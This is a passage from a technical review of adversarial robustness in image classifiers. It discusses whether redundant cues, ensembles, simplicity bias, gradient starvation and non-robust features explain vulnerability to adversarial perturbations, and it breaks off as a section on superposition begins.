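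An attacker who can shift every coordinate by $2\eta$, here 0.06, moves the average of the faint cues from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, and the classifier that relies on them is now almost always wrong. The strong cue barely moves. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer combination gets round this. Against such an attacker, any classifier with a clean error rate of at most $e$ has robust accuracy of at most

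$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

For $p = 0.95$ and a clean error of 1%, the bound is 19%.

The proof uses two inputs that look the same to the classifier, with the strong cue pointing to $+1$ and the faint cues to $-1$. One is a clean input with label $-1$ whose strong cue is wrong. The other has label $+1$ and a correct strong cue, but an attacker has reversed its faint cues. The classifier has to treat the two alike. Inputs of the first kind make up 5% of clean data, so a classifier that may err on only 1% of clean data must get at least four-fifths of them right. It then gets at least four-fifths of the second kind wrong. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, so robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$, and distributing the 1% of errors differently cannot raise it. A classifier that uses the strong cue alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

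This evidence against using more cues depends on the attacker's budget. Shifting 10,000 coordinates by 0.06 is a change of Euclidean length 6. If the attacker instead has a Euclidean budget of 1.5, it can still reverse the strong cue every time, but the average of the faint cues is right about 93% of the time. Relying on many faint cues is then the better choice, even though the data are the same.

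When an attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, every weight in a linear classifier lets the attacker shift the output further, as in the sum $\varepsilon m n$. A cue is therefore worth using only if its average agreement with the label exceeds $\varepsilon$, and in the data model, adversarial training gives the faint cues no weight. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar threshold when they trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels by how well each predicts the digit and used ordinary training on only the best. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Ordinary training on a few strong pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training on all the pixels.

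One objection is that the attacked input may no longer belong to its original class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) examines a two-coordinate version of the model and considers an input with label $+1$ whose strong cue is already wrong. Once the attacker reverses the weak cue as well, nothing in the input favours $+1$, so it is hard to call the result a misclassified $+1$. The same objection applies to the larger example, where after a typical attack the strong cue favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the faint cues together favour the other label by about 65 million to 1. Going by the input alone, the classifier is right to change its answer. The theorem describes genuine adversarial examples only if something outside the data fixes the true class, such as a person who sees the strong cue but not the faint ones. That is a reasonable picture of how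 people look at photographs, but it is an added assumption.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes the model's relevance to real pictures. It found that images from different classes that lie very close together are too rare to appear in the test sets of standard benchmarks, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those sets should be possible. The trade-off people observe would then come from their training methods.

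The faint cues carry some information about the label, but *One Bit Matters* attributes adversarial examples to inputs that carry none. It calls these inputs "redundant", meaning irrelevant to the label rather than extra evidence for it. Its opening example is a tiny network that checks whether two bits match but also receives a third, irrelevant bit. Two weights connect the third bit to the network, and each can be $-1$, 0 or 1. The network answers correctly on all eight possible inputs only when both weights are zero. With any of the other eight weight settings, it gets between four and six inputs wrong.

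The general theorem splits a classifier into a feature extractor $T$ and a decision rule that acts on its output. An extractor is sufficient if it keeps all the information about the label that the input holds, and minimal if it also has the lowest entropy of any extractor that does so. Redundancy is the excess,

$$R(T(X);Y) = H(T(X)) - H(T^{\min}_Y(X)).$$

The theorem states that if $T$ is sufficient and adversarial examples exist, then $T$ is not minimal. The proof replaces the features of each adversarial example with those of an ordinary input and concludes that the altered extractor has lower entropy. One step relies on $x \log x$ always increasing with $x$, but the function decreases until $x$ reaches about 0.37. This error may be repairable, because merging two outcomes never raises entropy.

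A stronger objection is that a classifier using only the sign of the first of the hundred coordinates is a counterexample to the theorem. Its feature is a single bit that matches the label on clean data, so its redundancy is zero. An attacker can still flip the answer by changing that coordinate by slightly more than 1, even though the other 99 coordinates continue to indicate the true class. The counterexample fails only if the data distribution includes attacked inputs, because the single bit is then no longer sufficient. But that assumption makes the theorem nearly trivial, since a feature that matches the true label even under attack cannot mislead the classifier.

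The measurements in *One Bit Matters* fit the narrower idea. As the networks became more robust through training on adversarial examples, the entropy of their last-layer features fell, as we would expect if they had learned to ignore irrelevant detail. This drop isn't evidence against cues that always agree, because entropy doesn't count them as redundant. The paper's advice to reduce redundancy by compressing the input is also mainly about discarding detail that is irrelevant to the answer.

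### Cues that never occur together

In the hundred-cue example, every input contains every cue, but a picture contains only some of the possible cues. A photograph of a car, for example, has wheels but no beak. Li and colleagues' theorem about feature averaging covers the extreme case, in which each input contains exactly one of $k$ features.

Each feature is the centre of one cluster of data. The centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are at right angles to one another, and each has length $\sqrt{d}$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. An input is one of the centres plus random noise, $x = \mu_j + \xi$, with unit variance in every dimension. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes of roughly equal size, and the network learns from the class labels alone. For a two-layer ReLU network that starts from small random weights, Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to three things:

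1. Clean accuracy is almost perfect.
2. The weights of every neuron that votes for a class approach a multiple of the sum of that class's centres, so each neuron responds to an average of the features.
3. Robust accuracy is almost zero against changes of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

The third point follows from the second by a short calculation. Leaving out noise and constant factors, the averaging network's score under attack is the inner product of the input with

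$$v = \sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j - \sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j,$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters of the two classes. An input at the centre $\mu_1$ scores $d$. The vector $v$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so a step of $d/\sqrt{kd} = \sqrt{d/k}$ in the opposite direction cancels the score. The step takes away a little of every positive feature, including those that the input never had, and adds a little of every negative one. Because the neurons add these small amounts together, the attack succeeds.

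A network with a separate neuron for each cluster can withstand changes of order $\sqrt{d}$ if each neuron responds only when its own feature is strongly present, because small amounts of nine other features then activate no neurons. In Li and colleagues' synthetic test, with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is about 17.5. Half the distance between two cluster centres, which is roughly the most any classifier could withstand, is about 39.

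Adding cues together thus helps when all of them are present and hurts when only one is. Summing $k$ detectors makes the score $\sqrt{k}$ times as sensitive to a well-aimed change. If all $k$ cues are present, the score is also $k$ times as large, so the attacker needs a change $\sqrt{k}$ times as large. If only one is present, the score is no larger than before, so a change $1/\sqrt{k}$ times as large is enough. For photographs, the effect presumably lies somewhere in between, depending on how many of a class's cues a typical picture shows.

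In the theorem's setting, two neurons are enough for clean data, one for each class. The robust solution uses at least $k$, and a test on clean data would show no benefit from the extra ones. So a representation that looks wasteful protects the network here, even though no input contains repeated evidence.

Li and colleagues address this by training a network to predict the cluster, then adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. They prove that each neuron then aligns with a single centre and that the network is robust to changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. They also show that the finer labels alone do not guarantee this, by constructing a network that predicts every cluster correctly but mixes the features and fails at $\sqrt{d/k}$, like the first network. The robustness also depends on gradient descent, which happens to find the separated solution when the network is trained on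 cluster labels.

The test on real images used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST task was to separate odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate the first five classes from the other five. For each dataset, one ResNet18 was trained on the two coarse labels and another on all ten, and the second network's ten scores were then converted into a two-way answer. Under projected gradient descent attacks with a Euclidean budget, the networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

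This is consistent with the theory but doesn't quite confirm it, because ten labels also give a network more information about each picture, which might help for other reasons. The averaging is easier to see. When Li and colleagues retrained just the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network, training with two labels produced neurons that mixed the five classes grouped under one label about equally, while training with ten labels produced neurons that each matched one class. In the synthetic data, the averaging persisted with fifty times as many examples, but it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights. Adversarial training partly separated the features, and the resulting network was slightly less robust than one trained with finer labels.

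### Ensembles of models and defences

Engineers have often tried to get robustness by combining several models or defences, which is a practical test of whether more cues help. In an early, discouraging result, He, Wei and colleagues (*Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2017) broke all three combined defences they attacked, using full knowledge of how each one worked.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, then raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. The combined detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone, even though the two methods look complementary because reducing the colour levels erases small changes to many pixels and smoothing erases large changes to a few. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the undefended classifier changed the picture by an average Euclidean distance of 0.214. Colour reduction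 raised this to 0.945. Smoothing left it at 0.205, so it gave no protection against an attacker who allowed for it.

He and colleagues then combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently. Fooling all three took hardly more distortion than fooling the best one. They suggest this is partly because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one defence often fools another. In terms of the hundred-cue example, the defences behaved more like copies than like separate coordinates.

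Separately trained networks can also behave like copies. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained ten ResNet18 classifiers from the same pretrained starting point and took the mean or median of their scores. Under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the accuracy of both ensembles fell to about 0%.

Their own defence looks for variety inside a single network. It has three parts:

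1. The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise and jitter.
2. Small added classifiers read an answer from many intermediate layers as well as the last.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the answers. It rescales the scores so that no layer and no class can dominate, then takes a middling or third-highest score for each class in place of the average.

Like the majority vote among a hundred cues, CrossMax prevents one wildly wrong score from deciding the result. An experiment on a ResNet152 gave reason to expect the layers to differ. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the network's final answer, most of the earlier layers still indicated the original class. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly fooled only layers in the same group. The case for redundancy depends on this kind of separate failure, but each attack targeted only one layer, and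 an attacker who knows about the defence will target all of them together.

Without adversarial training, their best models scored about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes. The leading adversarially trained models at the time scored 74% and 43%. Light adversarial training raised their models' scores to 78% and 51%. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, in the version for models with random components.

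Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness disappeared under a stronger attack. The defence suffered from gradient masking, which means that its gradients do not point towards the adversarial examples that exist nearby. The random noise made the loss extremely jagged, and CrossMax hid the useful directions. They therefore attacked a version that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, averaged the gradients over many random draws, and tested the resulting pictures on the real defence. On 100 test pictures per dataset, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

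Those are corrected figures. The first version of the evaluation reported nearly zero, but its code started each round of the attack from the previous round's output, so over twenty rounds the change to the image could reach 160/255 instead of 8/255. Fort (2025) identified the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and fixed it. Fort also reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of the network.

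Fort adds that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list, mostly agreed with the model that an altered picture of a house showed a road and an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. If such cases are common, the measured robust accuracy is a little too low, but two pictures are too few to establish that. Some but not all of the changes in the adversarial examples that Zhang and colleagues printed were easy to interpret.

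The corrected score of 11% to 14% is far below what adversarial training achieves. It may still be a real gain for a defence without adversarial training, since an ordinary network scores about zero at this budget, but a better attack could lower it further. The defence that Zhang and colleagues attacked combined multiple resolutions, noise and layer voting, so their result doesn't show how much of the remaining robustness is due to overlapping cues.

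Later work has concentrated on making the members of an ensemble fail differently, but improving each member can make them more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that lowering each model's Lipschitz constant makes it individually more robust but reduces the variety among the models. Attacks then transfer more easily between them, which hurts the ensemble. A training method called LOTOS restores some of the variety and makes the ensemble more robust to transferred attacks.

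*CEAR* (2026) trains the members of an ensemble to differ, combines their outputs with rules that resist outliers, and obtains larger certified radii than earlier ensembles. A certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out any successful attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. Diversity may not account for all of the gain, because the same training also smooths the decision boundaries, and smoothness alone improves robustness. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which tested network intrusion detectors, ensembles built without deliberate diversity averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on the robustness test, below some of the individual models.

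A direct way to measure whether models fail separately is to count how many different attacks it takes to break them. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) did this for pools of MNIST classifiers. Models in the least varied pool differed only in their random starting weights. An attacker needed more distinct perturbations to break the same share of the most varied pool, whose models also differed in architecture, data and training method. After the researchers trained twenty of the varied models further on labels from a single teacher network, breaking 85% of them took substantially fewer attacks, although each model was individually about as easy to attack as before. Pools of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus showed a similar drop compared with their parent models.

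This count comes close to testing the first two premises. If no single permitted change can fool half of a pool, a majority vote of that pool is safe within the budget, even if every member is easy to fool on its own. It is hard to show that no such change exists, because the measured count is only an upper bound, and a better search might find one perturbation that replaces several.

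## Which cues networks learn

Ordinary training only minimizes loss on the training data, so it does nothing to make the cues inside a single network fail separately. Some experiments suggest that networks trained this way learn too few cues, and others suggest that they learn many brittle ones.

Many of these experiments test distribution shift, which is a different problem from attack. In a distribution shift, the inputs change because, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or a cow is photographed on a beach. The change may be large, but unlike an attacker's changes, it isn't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses and cause errors.

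A shortcut is a cue that works on the training distribution but fails when conditions change. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, then grass is a shortcut for recognising cows. It fails when a cow is on a beach, but a faint perturbation may be unable to hide the grass in a photograph because it fills much of the picture. By contrast, a faint pattern in the animal's coat could identify cows everywhere and still be easy for a perturbation to reverse.

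*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates shortcuts with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could give perfect answers on those pages either by learning chess or by following the arrows. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but once the network has done so, nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess as well.

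### Relying on the simplest cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew every available cue. In one dataset, each input has 50 coordinates. On the first, one class has positive values and the other has negative values, so a single cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one coordinate determines the label, so the data contain 50 redundant cues.

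To find out which cues a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which destroys its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates did not change the networks' answers, and it did not noticeably change their scores. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates, and with different architectures, optimisers and activation functions. The networks could use the complex coordinates, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

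Networks trained on pictures behaved in the same way. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

This makes the networks less robust to attack. In the 50-coordinate data, a classifier that averaged separate judgements from $d$ coordinates would withstand Euclidean changes of order $\sqrt{d}$, for the same reason that a sum of a hundred cues is more robust than a single cue. A network that relies on one coordinate withstands only changes of a fixed size, about a seventh as large when $d$ is 50. Shah and colleagues also searched for universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on most inputs. Over 99% of the perturbation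 budget went to changing the simplest cue.

The preference for simplicity can even lower clean accuracy. In another dataset, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and the complex cues were always right. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 95%, after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. The premise that training removes apparent waste therefore needs some revision, since these networks never learned the spare cues, even when those cues were better, and so had none to discard.

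Neither of the usual remedies solved the problem. Combining networks into an ensemble helped when all the cues were equally complex, because networks with different random starting weights relied on different coordinates. An ensemble of ten scored about 20 percentage points higher than a single network on clean data. But when the data included one simple, unreliable cue, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten scored 75%, the same as a single network.

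Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training on data with ten simpler cues and ten more complex ones. A classifier using all twenty could withstand changes of length 0.62, and one using only the simpler ten could withstand 0.30. The adversarially trained networks reached perfect robust accuracy against changes of length up to 0.25 by combining several of the simpler cues. At 0.30 and above, training failed and the networks did no better than chance. Adversarial training thus made the networks use more cues, as the case for redundancy predicts, but only simpler ones.

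The corresponding test on the digit-and-photograph pictures is weaker evidence. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 98% and 99%, and Shah and colleagues report that the networks still did not use the photographs. (Their table gives an accuracy of about 50% with the photographs shuffled, which would mean that the networks did use them, so the figure presumably belongs to the shuffled digits.) But the attacker could change each pixel by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the usual limit for photographs of this kind. Changes that large would probably destroy any cue in the photograph, so using it may not have made the networks more robust.

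### How one cue starves another

The usual loss function gives a mechanism for this neglect. For a two-class problem, let $m$ be the network's score multiplied by the correct label, so that a large positive $m$ means a confident correct answer. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient pushes $m$ upwards with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

During training, the update to each cue's weight is scaled by the same error term, which is one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. This term is 0.5 when the network is undecided between two classes and almost zero when it is confident and right. Once one cue has made the network confident, the weights on the other cues therefore almost stop growing.

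Suppose one cue is always $3y$ and another is always $y$, where $y$ is the label, and a linear classifier starts with both weights at zero. The first weight grows three times as fast as the second. When $m$ reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067. Without the first cue, the second would need a weight of 5, ten times as large, to bring the loss equally low.

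Starvation isn't always harmful. In this example, weights in the ratio 3 to 1 are the best possible defence against a Euclidean attack, because the second cue is weaker. Starvation is harmful when a cue would be strong if the network learned it, but is slow to learn because it is complex.

*Gradient Starvation* shows that a network can ignore one useful feature when another already separates the classes. Its example uses points in a plane that a curved boundary separates well. Moving the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes, wide enough for a straight line. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units then learns the straight line, which passes very close to the data, and ignores the points' vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves that, in a linearised network with two coupled features,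 strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores. The network can no longer become extremely confident from one cue, so the training signal doesn't fade and the network keeps learning the cues it picks up more slowly.

Spectral decoupling worked well under distribution shift. One task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 when colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network given only grey pictures. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used the colour shortcut, and it failed as badly as the ordinary one on pictures that contained colour but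 no digit. When a digit was also present, its shape outweighed the colour. The result depended on using test data to choose the strength of the penalty, so the method may do worse for a user without such data.

The same penalty raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 67.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The paper lists the attacked pictures as "out-of-distribution" data, which hides the difference between the two tests. The attack used was projected gradient descent, and one designed for this penalty might lower the score considerably, as happened to the multi-resolution ensemble of Fort and Lakshminarayanan.

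The same mechanism may also help networks generalise. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", suggests that this mechanism keeps a network from fitting the peculiarities of individual examples. However, it also makes the network miss rare but very informative features.

### Keeping features that look redundant

Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that training doesn't favor keeping redundant features. If the rest of the network already carries a feature's information about the training labels, the feature does nothing to lower the training loss. The same feature might still be the one that matters on new data.

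The simplest test compared ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. The network trained with weight decay reached 94.9% accuracy, and the one trained without it reached 91.4%. Each network was then frozen, and a new linear classifier was trained on its last-layer features to recognise the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The classifier scored 29.2% using the features learned with weight decay and 49.7% using those learned without it. Weight decay, a pressure towards economy, had improved the network on its own task while removing much of what it could have used for another.

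They also trained ResNet50 networks separately on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They joined the networks' last-layer features into one long list and trained linear classifiers on it to label ImageNet photographs and to identify species in the iNaturalist collection.

| Source of the features | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | iNaturalist accuracy |
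|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One ResNet50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% |
| Four ResNet50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten ResNet50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% |

The extra networks look nearly superfluous on ImageNet, where ten of them do no better than one wide network, but they add almost twelve percentage points on iNaturalist. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, because the wide network has more parameters and barely improves. The two rows with four networks have the same architecture and differ only in whether their features came from one training run or four. This is good evidence that a single run leaves out useful features that look redundant on the training data.

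This evidence concerns new tasks and new data, however, and does not carry over to attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble of ten separately trained networks had almost no accuracy under attack. Such networks can evidently differ enough to help with new species while sharing a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

Another way to use spare features is to stop a classifier from depending on a few of them. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, commonly up to half of them. *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (2024) masks more than 90% of the units in a pretrained network's representation while adapting it to a new task, then tests it on data from a different distribution. With 90% of units masked at each step, a classifier that relies on one unit loses it nine times in ten, while one that relies on a hundred units carrying the same evidence loses them all with probability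 $0.9^{100}$, or about three in 100,000. Training this way therefore favors spreading the weight over many features.

The features have to exist already, which may be why dropout made no difference in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Their networks, trained from scratch with dropout rates of 5% and 10%, never learned the complex cues. Also, as with diffuse redundancy, a network that tolerates the random loss of units won't necessarily tolerate a changed input.

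Ordinary settings of the training algorithm can push in the opposite direction. Gradient descent is normally noisy because it estimates each step from only a few examples. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) found that with large steps, the training loss soon stops falling and the network bounces across a valley in the loss. The paper's analysis suggests that the noise meanwhile shrinks features that aren't needed to fit the data, so that only a few distinct features respond to each input. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the step size and schedule could reduce the error on clean test images from 35% to 12%. An engineer tuning for clean accuracy would therefore choose settings that favour sparse features, even without intending to.

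### Brittle cues that really predict the label

The opposite diagnosis comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

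and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but is not reliable under adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training does not distinguish non-robust features from robust ones, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks learn non-robust features because these features predict the label well.

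In their first experiment they tried to remove those features from the training pictures:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, start from an unrelated picture and adjust its pixels until the network's last-layer activations match those of the original.
3. Give the new picture the original's label, and train a fresh network on the new pictures in the ordinary way.

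The new pictures should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. They tested everything on real CIFAR-10 pictures, with Euclidean attacks.

| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
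| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the third set of pictures, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust network. This suggests that removing information from the data made the network more robust, which fits poorly with the idea that vulnerable networks simply have too few cues.

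In the second experiment, the researchers kept only the non-robust features. They perturbed each picture by a length of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it as that class. A person would see wrongly labelled pictures, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". When the new labels were random, a new network trained only on these pictures scored 63.3% on real, correctly labelled ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

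In another experiment, the researchers moved every label to the next class in the list, so that all dogs were labeled as frogs, for example. The visible content of each picture then predicted its new label perfectly, and a network that relied on that content would misclassify real pictures. The trained network still classified 43.7% of real pictures correctly and gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. The faint perturbations must therefore contain cues that hold for real pictures, and networks learn them even when obvious cues are available. This also explains why one attack fools many networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar brittle cues.

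### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such cues. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. With each pixel changed by at most 8/255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the experiment that moved every label along by one class. A network trained on his perturbed pictures got 2.5% of real pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on pictures from the ordinary attack.

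In Nakkiran's other example, the task is to tell all-white pictures from all-black ones, with a little noise in every pixel and one label in ten wrong. The cues are redundant, since each colour picture has 3,072 values and any one of them reveals whether the picture is white or black. The two classes are 2 apart on each value, so a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such pictures. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost any test picture.

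The data could hardly contain more agreeing cues, so a lack of cues cannot explain this failure. To fit a wrongly labelled white picture among correctly labelled ones, the network must change its answer over a very short distance, which requires a high Lipschitz constant. Ilyas and colleagues accept the result, but reply that they meant only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to remain after every bug is fixed, not that all of them do.

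Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common two kinds of adversarial example are. They showed each example to four more networks, trained the same way from different random seeds. If the four networks' outputs hardly changed, they counted the example as a bug of the attacked network. If the outputs changed about as much as they do between two real pictures of different classes, the attack had altered features that all the networks use.

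The share of successful attacks that exploited bugs fell as the allowed change per pixel grew. For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks at 1/255 per pixel moved the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the difference between real classes. This dropped to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore matter mainly for very small changes, and at the usual limit of 8/255 nearly every successful attack reverses cues that other networks share.

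The two faults also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64% to 28% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it left the average per-pixel change needed to alter the shared features at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

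Crawford and colleagues also qualify the first of the Ilyas experiments. A network that they trained on rebuilt "robust" pictures kept 42.2% accuracy against attacks of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had interpreted such a gap as evidence that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found that about nine in ten of the successful attacks at 8/255 altered shared features, so non-robust features must have survived in the rebuilt pictures. They suggest that a robust feature can be made up of many non-robust ones, and that ordinary training picks out the parts. If so, a feature may be robust because of how the network combines its evidence, and there is no fixed way to divide the features in a dataset into robust and non-robust ones.

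### When attack and shift pull apart

Using more cues can make a classifier more robust to an attacker but more vulnerable to a shift in the data. Suppose the shape of an animal and its background both equal the label, $+1$ or $-1$, throughout the training data. A classifier that uses only the shape withstands any Euclidean change shorter than 1. One that adds the two cues together withstands any change shorter than $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so an adversarially trained classifier will use both. If the background reverses in a new setting, the shape-only classifier is still always right, but the other's score is always zero, so it does no better than chance.

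Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show this conflict for linear regression on data with separate "core" and "spurious" features. Adversarial training increases reliance on the spurious features when the attack is limited by the Euclidean size of its changes. When the limit is instead on the largest change to any one feature, this happens only if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones, which makes them harder for an attack to reverse. They also find that spurious correlations can improve robustness to attack if they still hold in the test data. A background that fills most of a photograph seems to meet both conditions.

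Results on distribution shift are therefore poor evidence about adversarial robustness. Zhang and Bottou's extra features help with unfamiliar data, but that doesn't make them hard for an attacker to reverse. Likewise, an adversarially trained network may resist small perturbations by relying on image backgrounds.

### Too few cues or too many?

The two diagnoses conflict less than they seem to, partly because Shah and colleagues count input coordinates that could each determine the label, while Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the picture that agrees with the label. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that averages 10,000 faint signals uses 10,000 cues by one count and one cue, the average, by another. Under either count, one small change to the input reverses every cue the classifier uses.

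How much an extra cue helps depends on how far the changes that reverse it also reverse the others. Let each of $k$ cues measure the input along its own direction of unit length, and let each have the value 1 on a clean picture. If any two directions have an inner product of $c$, the sum of the cues withstands a Euclidean change of length

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)c}}.$$

With $c = 0$ the length is $\sqrt{k}$, as for the hundred separate cues earlier, and with $c = 1$ the cues are copies.

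| Number of cues | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.2 | 1 |

When cues overlap even modestly, most of the extra ones add little protection. At $c = 0.1$, ten cues give over 70% of the protection that any number could, because the length never exceeds $1/\sqrt{c}$. A network that learns only the simplest cue is at the top of the table, while one that learns thousands of brittle cues may be near the bottom, but in a column where the overlap means that extra cues help little. The formula covers only linear cues and doesn't apply to the bugs that Nakkiran found, which come from the shape of the decision boundary. For the attacks that dominate at ordinary budgets, the number of cues matters less than whether one small change can reverse them all.

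## Superposition as a cause of vulnerability

The way a network stores cues partly determines how easily one change can reverse several of them. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature also alters the network's readings of others.

### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with only two neurons can be drawn as a sheet of paper on which every activation vector is a point. Suppose the layer represents five features, each as an arrow of equal length from the centre to a corner of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, and all other pairs are 144° apart. On a sheet, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other, so the five features have to overlap.

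If the arrows have length 1 and the activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own value. The sum is interference, the combined contribution of the other features active on the same input. The weight of each contribution is the cosine of the angle between that feature's arrow and the first feature's arrow, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest.

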